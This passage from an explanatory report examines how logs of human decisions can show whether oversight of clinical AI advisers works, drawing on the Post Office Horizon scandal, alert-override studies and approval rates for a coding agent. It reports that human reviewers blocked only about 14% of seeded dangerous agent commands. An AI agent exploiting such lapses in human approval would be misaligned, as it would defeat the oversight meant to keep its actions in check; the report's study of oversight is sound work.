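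Some proposed designs go further and use a blockchain, in which many parties hold the log and agree on each addition. Alu and Oluwadare (2026), in *An auditable and source-verified framework for clinical AI decision support*, warn that public blockchains may be too slow for clinical work and prefer systems with restricted membership. Wu and colleagues see no benefit within one institution, though they think shared agreement could matter between institutions, such as a hospital and an insurer. Neither paper compares the options in a working hospital.

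All these methods show that an entry has not changed since the system wrote it, but they cannot show that it was true when written. Crosby and Wallach concede that a malicious user "could insert garbage", which the log would preserve. The log would also preserve an entry made under a borrowed staff card, or a sensor reading that is 30 mg/dL too high.

### The Post Office Horizon case

The UK Post Office began installing Horizon, an accounting system run by Fujitsu, in its branches around 2000. The self-employed postmasters in charge of most branches had to use it and make up any cash shortfall it showed. The Post Office prosecuted many of them for theft, fraud or false accounting. City AM's *Post Office and Fujitsu chiefs ‘maintained fiction’ on faulty Horizon system* puts the number prosecuted at about 1,000, of whom only 50 to 60 escaped conviction.

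According to the Court of Appeal's judgment in *Hamilton & Others v Post Office Ltd* (2021), an earlier civil trial found 25 different bugs in the Horizon system that could affect branch accounts, and evidence that 22 of them had done so with lasting effect. The Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2025) found that staff knew or should have known that the first version of Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate".

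That civil trial was the High Court's *Bates & Ors v the Post Office Ltd* (2019), and the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry (2026) has published the judgment. Mr Justice Fraser found that Fujitsu could insert, edit or delete branch transactions without the postmaster's knowledge. An inserted transaction would look as though the postmaster had made it. Fujitsu kept no logs of its most privileged users before 2009, and until July 2015 the logs recorded only when those users signed on and off. Staff used one powerful support role 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, roughly once every working day, and the experts on both sides could find out little about what the staff had done with it.

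A hash chain would not have solved this, because if an engineer adds a transaction under a postmaster's name, the chain preserves the wrong name. The postmasters needed a separate identity for every engineer, a visible entry for every remote change, and a log of those changes that the engineers could not edit. Fujitsu had a paper process for approving changes, but it issued a substantial share of the forms after the changes had been made, and the person who requested a change was often also the one meant to monitor it.

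Secrecy was sometimes deliberate. The Court of Appeal quotes a 2010 note about a bug then affecting about 40 branches. One proposed solution was for Fujitsu to write a corrected value into each branch's accounts. The note lists the moral implications of "changing branch data without informing the branch" as one of the risks.

Horizon also had a reasonably good log, which the Post Office mostly didn't consult. Fujitsu kept an audit store that recorded every keystroke in a branch. The judge mentions gaps and duplicates in it but considered it far better evidence than the management reports the Post Office used instead. In October 2012 a postmaster at Lepton received a demand for £76.09 because those reports listed him as having reversed a customer's telephone bill payment. He paid, denied the reversal and brought in a forensic accountant. A Fujitsu engineer finally looked at the audit store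 and found that the postmaster had not reversed the payment. Fujitsu charged hundreds of pounds for each request beyond an annual allowance, and the judgment notes signs that this deterred the Post Office from asking.

The case also shows that reconciliation can reveal a discrepancy between two records without showing which one is wrong. The Post Office compared branch data with the records of banks and other clients, and issued more than 100,000 corrections a year where they differed. The judge concluded that it should never have issued 23% of the corrections involving Santander that postmasters disputed.

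English law made this harder to challenge. A party relying on computer evidence once had to show that the computer had worked properly. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that, since that rule was repealed, courts have presumed that a computer was operating correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Postmasters could hardly supply such evidence when Fujitsu held the records of bugs and remote changes. The UK government reasonably argues that changing the presumption would not stop a party from misleading a court, but accepts that a change could help defendants question the evidence against them. Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that the presumption was still in force in March 2026, when Baroness Chakrabarti proposed an amendment to remove it.

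A hospital that buys an insulin adviser is in a position rather like the Post Office's, with its nurses in the position of the postmasters. The contract should let the hospital read its own log without paying per request, and should require the supplier to show the hospital every change it makes remotely. A nurse accused of approving a dangerous dose should be able to see the original entry, not just a manager's summary of it.

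### Patients' data in the log

A decision record is unusually revealing because it contains a copy of the input. Fourteen days of glucose readings show roughly when a patient eats and whether her nights are disturbed. The recorded reason for an override may include something she told only the nurse. The first precaution is to copy only the data the adviser used, not the rest of her medical record.

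Replacing her name with a pseudonym such as P-2093 helps if the list linking codes to names is kept elsewhere under separate control. It doesn't make her anonymous, because no two people have the same fortnight of readings, so anyone with another copy of her sensor data could find her in the log. EU and UK data protection law still treats such records as personal data when the organisation holding them can link them back to her.

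Crosby and Wallach leave secrecy to encryption, which hashing can't replace. If a log stores only the hash of "P-2093", an intruder can hash all 10,000 codes of that form in an instant and see which one matches. Adding a long random number to the text before hashing prevents this, as long as the number stays secret.

Access rules can follow from what each person has to do.

| Person | Needs to see | Does not normally need |
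|---|---|---|
| Ward nurse | Her own decisions and her current patients' records | Colleagues' decision times |
| Reviewer | A sample of records under pseudonyms | Names |
| Developer | Inputs, proposals, decisions and reason codes | Patient or staff identities |
| Supplier's engineer | Faults and system events | Patient records, unless the hospital opens one |
| Incident investigator | The complete record, with names | Unrelated patients |

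The system should also record each time someone views the log, since a curious colleague may otherwise expect nobody to notice. But access rules can also be too strict. Postmasters using Horizon could see their own transaction logs for only 42 days, later extended to 60, and could print them only on long till rolls. The Horizon judgment found that they could not properly investigate shortfalls with the information available to them.

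The reason to delete the input copies is the harm that a leak would do, since they are too small for storage costs to matter. This reason applies most to the raw readings. Subject to any legal minimum retention period, a hospital might delete the readings once the period for reviews and complaints has passed and keep the proposal, decision and versions for longer.

Erasing data is harder when entries can be added to a log but not removed. Patients in the EU and UK can ask an organisation to erase their data, although the right has exceptions, including for records that the law requires the organisation to keep. If the hospital deletes an entry from a hash chain, the codes after it fail verification, so a legitimate deletion looks like tampering.

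One solution is to encrypt each patient's data with a separate key and build the chain from the encrypted text. To erase the data, the hospital destroys the key. The chain can still be verified because the encrypted text hasn't changed, but nobody can read the data. This works even on write-once storage, provided that the key was never stored there and no backup of it survives. The override reason has to be encrypted too, or a note such as "woke shaky at 3 a.m." will still be readable after the readings are erased.

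Crosby and Wallach offer another method, called safe deletion. The system gives each entry a label, such as "keep", and passes it up the Merkle tree, so that the code for each branch also records whether anything below it is marked "keep". The operator can delete a branch that has no "keep" label and leave only its code. A checker can still confirm that nothing marked "keep" is missing. This suits routine expiry better than individual deletion requests, because someone has to choose the labels when the system writes the entries.

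Either way, after the erasure a reviewer can no longer judge whether the decision was right, though the hospital can still prove that it logged a decision on a certain evening.

### The log as surveillance of staff

Log entries about a patient's treatment also describe a nurse's work. Record 0412 shows that she took 75 seconds, and three months of records show how often she overrides the system, how she compares with her colleagues and when she seems to slow down. A hospital has to decide whether anyone should look at this information with the nurse's name attached.

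There is a good argument for recording what each person does. A ward average will hide a nurse who accepts every proposal within two seconds and who may need training or a lighter workload. Individual records also protect people. The keystroke data at Lepton cleared a postmaster, which branch totals could not have done.

One reason to report only group figures is that individual counts vary widely by chance. Suppose 20 nurses each answer 40 proposals in a quarter, and all have the same underlying override rate of 16%. They would average between 6 and 7 overrides each, but individual counts would commonly run from 2 to 11 (5% to 28%). A manager could easily take the nurse with 2 for careless and the one with 11 for obstructive. Differences between patients would widen the range further.

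People may also change what they do when a record can hurt them. The Court of Appeal describes postmasters who falsified their accounts to cover shortfalls that they could not pay and did not believe were theirs, because they understood that they might otherwise lose their posts. A nurse whose decision times are reported faces nothing so severe, but she could meet a target for careful review by leaving the screen open while she does something else. She might also stop giving honest reasons such as "no time to check".

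Monitoring might equally make a nurse more careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that accountability affects the strength of automation bias, but the effect need not be good. A nurse who expects blame for rejecting good advice may accept more advice, while one who expects blame for accepting bad advice may override too much.

A hospital can test this in much the same way as it would test a data quality display. It gives individual reports to randomly chosen wards and only ward totals to the rest, then compares how well each group tells wrong proposals from right ones. Decision times alone would be misleading, because they are the easiest thing for nurses to change for show.

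Until there is such evidence, it is more cautious to record decisions individually and report them in groups. The hospital then has the detail if needed and can control who sees it. It could identify staff by code and reveal a name only if a patient has come to harm or there are specific grounds to suspect misuse. Two people would have to approve the request, and the nurse would be told about it. Groups also need a minimum size, because when only one nurse works a night shift, the ward's average for that shift reveals her individual result.

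## Reviewing the log to see whether oversight works

A complete and unaltered log shows what nurses decided about each proposal. The hospital also needs to know whether they stopped the incorrect proposals, and the acceptance rate, the easiest figure to take from the log, hardly helps with that.

### Ninety per cent accepted

Suppose that in another quarter the hypothetical adviser again makes 1,000 insulin proposals, of which 82 are wrong. This time the nurses answer every proposal, accepting 900 and overriding 100. A panel of specialists then judges all 1,000.

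| | Overridden | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong proposals | 60 | 22 | 82 |
| Right proposals | 40 | 878 | 918 |
| All | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The 90% acceptance rate depends only on the bottom row. It would be the same if nurses had picked 100 proposals to override at random, catching about 8 of the 82 wrong doses, or if they had caught all 82 and needlessly overridden 18 others.

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) makes the same objection to research that counts how often people agree with an AI system. This review of 22 experiments distinguishes over-reliance (accepting wrong advice) from under-reliance (rejecting correct advice). The nurses over-relied on the adviser 22 times and under-relied on it 40 times.

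The table still can't show whether a nurse who accepted a correct dose worked it out herself or clicked without looking. In 20 of the 22 experiments, people made a decision before they saw the advice and another afterwards. A hospital could do this for a small random share of proposals by asking the nurse to enter her own dose before she sees the adviser's. The log would then show whether she keeps her dose when only hers is right and switches when only the adviser's is right.

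### Separating skill from caution

The nurses overrode 60 of the 82 wrong proposals, a hit rate of 73%. They also overrode 40 of the 918 right proposals, a false-alarm rate of 4.4%. The hospital needs both figures because nurses can raise the hit rate by overriding more proposals, whether right or wrong.

Signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people pick out a signal from noise, turns the two rates into one measure of skill and one of caution. It assumes that each proposal gives the nurse some impression of how wrong it looks. For right proposals these impressions form a bell curve. For wrong proposals they form a second curve of the same width, further towards "looks wrong". The nurse overrides any proposal whose impression passes her cut-off. The two measures are:

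*d'* = *z*(hit rate) − *z*(false-alarm rate)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(hit rate) + *z*(false-alarm rate)]

Here *z* converts a share into a position on a standard bell curve. A share of 50% gives 0, 73% gives 0.62 and 4.4% gives −1.71. For the nurses, *d'* is 0.62 + 1.71, or about 2.3, and *c* is −½ × (0.62 − 1.71), or about 0.55.

The sensitivity, *d'*, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, measured in standard deviations. At zero, the nurse is guessing. At 2.3, a nurse who saw one right and one wrong proposal side by side would pick out the wrong one about 95% of the time.

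The criterion, *c*, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the curves. At zero, the share of wrong proposals the nurse misses equals the share of right ones she overrides. A positive value means she wants stronger evidence before she overrides. If these nurses lowered their criterion from 0.55 to zero and their sensitivity stayed the same, they would catch 72 wrong proposals instead of 60, but would also override 112 right ones instead of 40.

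Whether that would be an improvement depends on what each kind of mistake costs. The earlier example put the loss from accepting a wrong dose at 20 units and the loss from working out a dose from scratch at 5. Overriding a wrong proposal then saves 15 units, and overriding a right one wastes 5. The criterion with the lowest total loss is:

best *c* = ln[(right proposals ÷ wrong proposals) × (loss wasted ÷ loss saved)] ÷ *d'*

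This gives ln(11.2 × 5/15) ÷ 2.33, or about 0.57. The nurses' cut-off is almost exactly where it should be, even though they miss more than a quarter of the wrong doses. Telling them to override more often would slightly increase the total loss.

Results for the whole ward can hide large differences between kinds of proposal. In the next table, the nurses catch nearly all the wrong proposals based on poor data but fewer than half of those based on good data.

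| Data | Wrong proposals overridden | Right proposals overridden | *d'* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 45 of 50 (90%) | 25 of 150 (17%) | 2.2 | −0.16 |
| Good | 15 of 32 (47%) | 15 of 768 (2%) | 2.0 | 1.07 |

The nurses' sensitivity is almost the same in both rows, so the lower hit rate for good data doesn't show that green marks make them careless. They miss more wrong doses when the data is good mainly because they demand much stronger evidence before they override, which is reasonable when so few proposals in that group are wrong. By the same formula, the best criterion is 0 for poor data and about 1.05 for good data. To catch more of the 17 wrong doses that were missed, the hospital would have to give nurses better information, such as recent changes in a patient's other medicines.

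These calculations assume bell curves of equal width, and the results for smaller groups are imprecise. With 15 caught out of 32, the true hit rate could plausibly be anywhere from 31% to 64%. The measures are nearly useless for a single nurse, because if 20 nurses share the work equally, each sees only about four wrong proposals in a quarter.

### A fall in overrides from 88% to 33%

*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* (Yu, Gomez-Cabello et al., 2025) reports that a new scoring framework reduced clinicians' override rate from 87.64% to 33.29%. The drop alone does not show that doctors had come to trust a better system or that oversight had improved.

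But no clinician accepted or overrode anything in the study. Yu and colleagues took 6,689 heart and circulation cases from the records of a Boston hospital, covering 2001 to 2012. A language model, Qwen 2.5, produced a diagnosis for each one. A formula then gave each diagnosis a score:

score = *w*₁ × confidence + *w*₂ × similarity + *w*₃ × length

Confidence was the model's rating of its evidence. Similarity measured how closely the wording matched the diagnosis on record. The length term gave the full score to diagnoses of 30 to 100 characters and 0.7 to the rest. If the score fell below a threshold, the study counted an override. The weights and the threshold depended on "transparency", the model's rating of how well it had explained itself.

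Suppose a diagnosis scores 0.75 for confidence, 0.4 for similarity and 1 for length. At moderate transparency the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, so the total is 0.67, which passes the threshold of 0.65. At low transparency the weights are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 and the threshold is 0.70, so the same diagnosis totals 0.60 and counts as overridden. At high transparency, a diagnosis with a similarity of 0.1 to the doctors' own would still pass if the model was fully confident, scoring 0.73 against a threshold of 0.55.

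Confident diagnoses therefore had few overrides largely because the formula usually gives confidence the greatest weight. Yu and colleagues attribute the fall in the rate from 87.64% to adjusting the parameters and refining the model, but setting every threshold to zero would have brought the rate down to 0%. The formula would also be hard to use on a new patient, because it needs the recorded diagnosis that the AI is supposed to help find.

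The paper also has some numerical errors. It gives the override rate for the most confident diagnoses as 1.7%, or 390 of 2,298 cases, but 390 would be 17%. The other totals imply 40 cases, so the error is probably in the count. Yu and colleagues call the work a proof of concept and leave a comparison with real physicians' overrides to future studies.

Even if a later study found the same fall among real doctors, that would not be enough, as a hypothetical set of 1,000 diagnoses shows. The AI is wrong in 300 of them both before and after the change.

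| | Overrides | Wrong diagnoses caught | Right diagnoses overridden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 876 | 290 of 300 (97%) | 586 of 700 (84%) |
| After, if oversight improved | 333 | 280 of 300 (93%) | 53 of 700 (8%) |
| After, if oversight collapsed | 333 | 100 of 300 (33%) | 233 of 700 (33%) |

In the last row, the doctors override a third of the right diagnoses and a third of the wrong ones, so their sensitivity is zero. To claim better oversight, researchers would have to show that the doctors' sensitivity had risen or that their criterion had shifted in a way that does less harm. The cases before and after would need to be equally hard. The researchers would also have to separate the doctors' contribution from the model's, because doctors should override a model less often when it makes fewer mistakes, even if they review it no better than before. Finally, the researchers would have to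 check the doctors' replacement diagnoses.

### Auditing the accepted proposals

A real hospital can't afford a panel to judge all 1,000 proposals. The panel needs a random sample of the 900 acceptances as well as the 100 overrides, because the errors that the nurses missed are all among the acceptances.

If experts judge 200 of the accepted proposals and find five wrong, the error rate in the sample is 2.5%. Wilson's method, a standard formula for small counts, gives a 95% range of about 1.1% to 5.7%, or roughly 10 to 51 errors among 900 acceptances. If the panel has also confirmed that 60 of the overrides were justified, the hit rate is between 60/111 and 60/70, or 54% and 86%. The hospital then knows that its nurses do much better than chance, but not whether they miss one wrong dose in seven or almost half. Even if the sample contained no errors, there could still be about 17 among the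 900.

The experts should see the inputs as the adviser had them at the time, but not the nurse's decision or what later happened to the patient, because a bad outcome can make a reasonable dose look wrong. The experts' own mistakes also matter a great deal when real errors are rare. In a sample of 200 proposals with five real errors, experts who wrongly reject 2% of the 195 correct ones will add about four false errors. A second expert should therefore check every proposal that the first one calls wrong, and some that the first one passes.

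The panel can find more errors for the same effort by oversampling, which means reviewing a larger share of the risky cases than of the rest. Suppose 100 of the accepted proposals either changed the dose by more than 30% or were accepted within a few seconds, and 14 of these are wrong. The other 800 include 8 wrong ones. If the panel reviews all 100 risky cases and a random 100 of the rest, it will probably find about 15 errors (14 + 1), compared with about five if it reviews a random 200 of all 900.

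The panel then has to weight the results, because it reviewed every risky case but only one in eight of the others. It found 14 errors among the 100 risky cases and one among the 100 others. The one error stands for eight, so the estimate for all 900 acceptances is 14 + 8, or 22 errors. Without weighting, the rate of 15 errors in 200 cases (7.5%) would give an estimate of 68. The weighted estimate is hardly more precise than one from a simple random sample, since the figure for the 800 ordinary cases rests on a single error. The advantage of oversampling risky cases is that it gives the ward more real mistakes to learn from.

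A hospital that chose risky cases to audit only by their amber and red marks for poor data would overlook 17 of the 22 errors these nurses missed. The nurses already catch 90% of the wrong proposals that rest on poor data, and only 5 of their missed errors are in that group.

### Seeded cases

This difficulty is worse in airport security, because bombs in luggage are so rare that a screener may never see one. Software therefore inserts images of weapons as seeded cases into X-rays of ordinary bags, records whether the screener spots them, and then reveals that they were tests.

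An insulin adviser could seed wrong doses in the same way on a working ward. If a nurse accepts one, the software has to intercept it before it reaches the medication system and tell the nurse at once. It also has to mark the case in the log so that nobody later mistakes it for part of the patient's treatment or uses it to retrain the adviser. If nurses caught 35 of 50 seeded cases in a quarter, their estimated hit rate for that kind of error would be between 56% and 81%. This range is narrower than the one from the audit, and producing it takes no expert time once the cases exist.

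The result applies only to errors like the seeded ones. A dose ten times too large is easy to invent but also easy to catch, so real errors found in an audit are better models for new seeded cases. Frequent tests could also make nurses more alert than usual, as in the earlier test of the data quality display, because fifty seeded cases would raise the share of wrong proposals from 8.2% to 12.6%.

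Coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer, provide a recent example of both approval rates and seeded cases. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says that the company's agent asked for permission by default before it ran commands or changed files, and warns that people stop paying close attention over time. According to Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, Anthropic reported an approval rate of 93% at the time. By August 2026, users approved 97% of requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*.

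Neither figure proves neglect. Anthropic acknowledges that most of the requests are probably for safe, routine commands, and if only 3% were objectionable, a perfect reviewer would approve 97%. The rise could mean that users had grown careless or that the agent had improved. The rate also excludes users who have turned the requests off. The software company Cosmic, summarising an Anthropic study from February 2026, reports that new users let the agent approve everything itself in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% for users with 750 sessions. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so some of them had stopped approving each step and instead watched and stepped in when needed. The study itself, reposted as The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), adds that part of the shift may be people changing a default they dislike.

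A test with dangerous commands gives much better evidence. According to the developer site Hyrax, human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% once they had answered 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. If the testers refused about 3% of safe commands, as ordinary users' 97% approval rate suggests, their sensitivity was about 0.8, far below the 2.3 for the nurses in the invented example.

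Anthropic sells the product and used this comparison to justify letting the classifier replace manual approval by default, so it has an interest in the result. The catch rates also don't show which reviewer is better without the false-alarm rates, since a classifier that blocked every command would have a 100% catch rate. But the human catch rate alone is low enough to show that clicking "approve" many times in a session was a weak safeguard.

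Users rejected the agent's plans 39% of the time, far more often than they refused single commands. Hyrax infers that developers read plans carefully but approve single commands by reflex. Another possible reason is that plans match what the user wanted less often than single commands do. If Hyrax is right, a hospital might get more careful reviews from nurses by giving them fewer, larger decisions, such as whether to approve a patient's doses for the whole day. The hospital could test this with seeded cases.

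### Decisions made in seconds

The log also records decision times. Very short ones may be a sign of neglect, but they may also reflect skill or easy cases.

Spillner, Ringe and colleagues came across this problem by accident in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025). They asked people online to predict whether university students would drop out. Each person made a first choice, saw an AI system's suggestion, usually with an explanation, and then made a final choice. To check whether people were reading, the researchers hid an instruction to pick the wrong answer inside one explanation. 87% of the people shown that explanation missed the instruction.

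Spillner and colleagues found that final choices that took under 2 seconds were right 75.1% of the time, compared with 66.8% for those that took over 20 seconds. They had expected the fastest participants to do worst. Participants spent roughly half as long on the final choice when the AI agreed with their first one, which suggests that many of the quick decisions were the clear ones. The hidden instruction was in the easiest task, where everyone who saw it had already chosen the right answer and the AI agreed.

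That partly excuses the participants, but they would not have made good overseers. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3% after they saw the AI's suggestions, but accepting every suggestion would have scored 73%, so as a group they added nothing to the AI's accuracy. No one could have seen this from the speed of the decisions, because both the quick and the slow ones looked respectable until someone compared them with the AI's score.

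For the nurses, reviewers can usefully compare the time spent on easy and hard cases. A nurse who takes 4 seconds over a routine dose and 40 over one with an amber mark is probably adjusting her effort to the risk, but one who takes 4 seconds over both may not be looking at the mark. Her results on seeded and audited cases can then confirm or dispel that suspicion.

Some review times are too short for the reviewer to have read the case. *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them* (2023), a ProPublica investigation with The Capitol Forum, described how the American health insurer Cigna handled some claims for tests and treatments. A program called PXDX compared each procedure with a list of diagnoses for which Cigna would pay. The program used fixed rules and was not adaptive, but a doctor had to sign each denial. Internal documents showed that Cigna's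 doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. A former Cigna doctor said it took 10 seconds to sign off 50 claims at a time.

If the doctors did not see the patients' records, as former employees said, skill can't explain a review like that. One patient, himself a doctor, appealed after Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer read the medical record and found the test justified.

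Cigna disputes this account. It told ProPublica that the system was meant to speed up payment, and it denied that doctors rejected claims without examining them. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), filed in a lawsuit by patients in California, the company calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate and says its doctors considered the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information before approving a denial. The judge had dismissed the patients' main claim for benefits but let them pursue claims for breach of the company's duty to its members and for unfair competition under California law. Both sides were still gathering evidence in August 2026, when they proposed in a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) to finish their written arguments about class-action status by March 2027. No court has yet decided whether the reviews were adequate.

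People outside Cigna also don't know how many of the 300,000 denials were wrong. Successful appeals aren't enough to estimate the number, because Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal, and those who do may have unusually strong cases. Auditors could estimate it by checking a random sample of the denials against the full medical records.

Cigna did read its logs, and each month it sent its doctors a scorecard showing how many PXDX cases they had cleared. Used alone, that measure ranks the fastest reviewer as the best. A later article by the same news organisations, which the campaign group PNHP reposted, describes dashboards from early 2022 that allowed four minutes to decide whether to approve an expensive treatment in advance. One former Cigna doctor recalled colleagues writing to say they could not do such cases properly in that time.

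### What override comments have revealed

Overrides can reveal faults in the software as well as in the overseer. The best evidence comes from hospital alerts, which warn clinicians about an order or suggest a treatment. Most of these alerts follow fixed rules. Clinicians override an alert by dismissing it, and they can often type a reason.

At Partners HealthCare, a hospital group in Boston, a student reading these reasons noticed that some sounded angry. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2019) followed this up in *Cranky comments*. For each of the 120 alert rules with at least 10 comments, they read up to 50 comments and checked them against the patients' charts and the rule's logic. They found that 62 rules were broken and another 13 needed improvement, which together made up more than a quarter of all the rules in use.

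One alert warned that a patient on the heart drug digoxin had low potassium or no recent potassium test. Clinicians replied that the test was there and the result was normal. The rule failed when the potassium field held a word instead of a number, such as "hemolyzed", which means that blood cells had burst and spoiled the sample. After a correction, weekly alerts fell from 977 to 474. Another alert, to which one doctor responded "you are stupid", recommended a beta blocker for patients who were already taking one, because the rule did not recognise carvedilol as a beta blocker.

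A rule counted as broken if it misfired even once in the sample, so the figure of 62 does not mean half the rules were useless. But the researchers did not check rules with few or no comments, and some of those were probably broken too.

Aaron and colleagues also tried to find the faulty rules automatically. Ranking rules by how often they drew comments did worse than chance, with 8 faulty rules in the top 20, when a random order would give about 12. Ranking them by the share of their comments that contained words or punctuation from a list of signs of annoyance found 16. A Naïve Bayes classifier, a simple machine-learning model that estimates from a comment's words whether it deserves investigation, found 17. Someone had to label about 1,200 comments to train it, so the hospital group kept the word list.

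Since 2019, language models have taken over some of this work. *Using AI-generated suggestions from ChatGPT to optimize clinical decision support* asked ChatGPT to improve seven alerts that human specialists had already reviewed, and Vedadi and colleagues used a language model to sort overseers' edits into types. People still look for broken rules as well. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts*, from 2025, includes a suicide-risk alert that was triggered by a diagnosis such as depression anywhere on the patient's problem list, whatever the reason for the admission.

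The seven alerts in the ChatGPT study came from Clickbusters, an alert clean-up at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. *Clinician collaboration to improve clinical decision support* (McCoy, Russo and colleagues, 2022) reports that the hospital had 419 alerts, which appeared 488,425 times a week. Staff accepted them 1.5% of the time. Volunteers each chose some alerts, studied the logs and comments, wrote to the colleagues who saw those alerts most, and checked the medical evidence. After two rounds of about three months, they had reviewed 84 alerts, changed 42 and switched off 10.

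Alerts then appeared about 71,000 fewer times a week, a fall of 15%. More than half of that fall came from switching off one unnecessary alert about managing chronic illness. McCoy and colleagues counted alerts and clicks but not patient outcomes, so they showed that staff were interrupted less, not that care became safer. An acceptance rate of 1.5% could have led managers to blame staff for ignoring advice, but the reviews showed that 52 of the 84 alerts needed changing or removing.

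Comments are useful only if people write them. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* found that 37.7% of overrides in two Saudi hospitals had no recorded reason. Staff typed their own reason for fewer than 1 in 200 overrides, and 68% of those entries were meaningless, such as "CCCC". The most common menu choice, "physician approved override", recorded only that a doctor agreed.

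A better menu can make the reasons more informative. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, a 2025 study of an alert about high blood pressure in kidney patients, recorded 742 overrides. For 283 of them, the clinician chose "will repeat the blood pressure measurement". These overrides were requests for more data, and a reviewer who counted them as disagreement might have changed a sound rule.

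Interviews can reveal things that aren't among a menu's options. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, one clinician said of an alert for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, "I don't think I've ever caught new sepsis because of it."

### Logs that nobody reads

The angry comments at Partners HealthCare described faults that staff could fix, and often explained them. Clinicians wrote as if someone would reply, but the people who maintained the alerts did not routinely read the comments. Wright, McEvoy and colleagues (2019), in *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records*, likewise found that some override reasons passed the matter to another person, who often could not see those reasons. The Post Office similarly left Horizon's keystroke records unread and relied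 on management reports.

Reading the comments need not take long. The 120 rules at Partners drew 36,369 comments in 660 days, about 55 a day, averaging 25 characters each. The hospital group now emails each day's comments to the team that maintains the alerts, with the angry ones highlighted.

Audits take more time. If an expert needs 10 minutes per case, judging 200 accepted proposals and 100 overrides takes 50 hours a quarter, before any second opinions. A hospital that can't spare this time could audit fewer cases and accept more uncertainty in the results, but it should make that choice openly and name the person responsible for the review. That person also needs the authority to get a faulty rule or threshold changed.

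The hospital can test its reviewers the same way as its nurses. It could occasionally add a made-up record with an obvious fault to the review queue, but not to the audit log, and see how long someone takes to report it.

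## Using the log to refine the model

At Partners HealthCare, staff read clinicians' comments and repaired faulty alert rules by hand. A trained model has no single rule to repair, so developers have to retrain it, and the log can supply the examples. They choose records, filter them by data quality and turn the recorded decisions into training labels. They then retrain the model, test it on adjudicated cases, release it under change control and log the new version. Making the labels is the hardest part because the log records what people decided, which may differ from what was right.

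### A million corrections at the European Central Bank

The European Central Bank keeps a database of about 7 million live securities, such as bonds and shares. Fixed rules flag suspicious entries, and data quality managers at the national central banks confirm or correct them. Mougan, Kanellos and colleagues (2022), in *Introducing explainable supervised machine learning into interactive feedback loops*, used the log of these corrections to train a model that predicts which entries need correcting. The log showed each changed entry before and after the change, and included over a million changes covering 25 types of error.

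The researchers trained the model on the oldest 60% of the data, tuned it on the next 20% and tested it on the newest 20%. Splitting by date imitates real use, where a model trained on past entries is applied to later ones. Of the four methods they tried, CatBoost, which combines many small decision trees, did best by a wide margin.

Managers can correct flagged entries in an interactive tool or change many entries at once in a bulk tool. Most of the audit records came from the bulk tool, but the researchers wanted to use the model in the interactive one. They therefore tested it again using only corrections from the interactive tool. In the table, precision is the share of flagged entries that a manager had changed, and recall is the share of changed entries that the model flagged.

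| Field | Precision, all | Recall, all | Precision, interactive | Recall, interactive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount outstanding | 0.409 | 0.762 | 0.502 | 0.230 |
| Coupon date | 0.063 | 0.305 | 0 | 0 |
| Security status | 0.456 | 0.801 | 0.455 | 0.746 |
| Maturity date | 0.409 | 0.505 | 0 | 0 |
| Issue date | 0.963 | 0.667 | 0 | 0 |
| Dividend amount | 0.369 | 0.551 | 0.500 | 0.621 |
| Instrument class | 0.735 | 0.996 | 0.249 | 0.365 |

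For issue dates, the model was nearly always right on the full test set but found nothing in the records from the interactive tool. Managers may use the bulk tool for systematic errors, so the model had probably learned to recognise a few mistakes that recurred thousands of times. A million records can therefore contain far fewer than a million distinct examples to learn from.

The model also ranked entries by the probability of an error multiplied by the value of the security. A 10% chance of an error in a €5 billion bond therefore ranks above a 90% chance in a €100 million bond. The researchers scored the ranking from 0 to 1, where 1 is the ideal order. In the interactive tool, the top ten entries scored 0.97 for coupon dates, although the model had flagged none of them. A ranking needs only relative probabilities, so it can work even when none is high enough to trigger a flag. But the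 scores for dividend amounts and instrument classes were 0, even over the top 1,000 entries, and the paper does not explain why.

Mougan and colleagues found these weaknesses before any full system went into production, so their study can't show whether the ranking would save managers time. The model also learned to predict whether a manager would change an entry, not whether the entry was wrong. Entries with unnoticed errors were therefore treated as correct in the training data.

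### Choosing and filtering the records

A hospital that wants to retrain its insulin adviser has to decide which log entries record a judgement about the dose. In the earlier quarter with seven types of entry, nurses accepted 620 proposals, modified 60, rejected 70 and never answered 200. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, a guide to training a code-writing assistant on its users' choices, counts a suggestion as rejected if the programmer doesn't press the Tab key within 10 seconds. That may be reasonable for someone already looking at the screen, but on the ward the same rule would raise overrides from 130 to 330, and most of them would reflect busy nurses rather than bad doses.

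Developers should leave out unanswered proposals, seeded cases and group approvals. They should trace each request for more data to the later proposal that settled it.

Next, developers remove records with bad input data, such as those from the week when a batch of sensors read too high and nurses correctly cut the doses. They should also recalculate the logged quality scores using what they have learned since, because sensors that passed every check at the time may later have been recalled.

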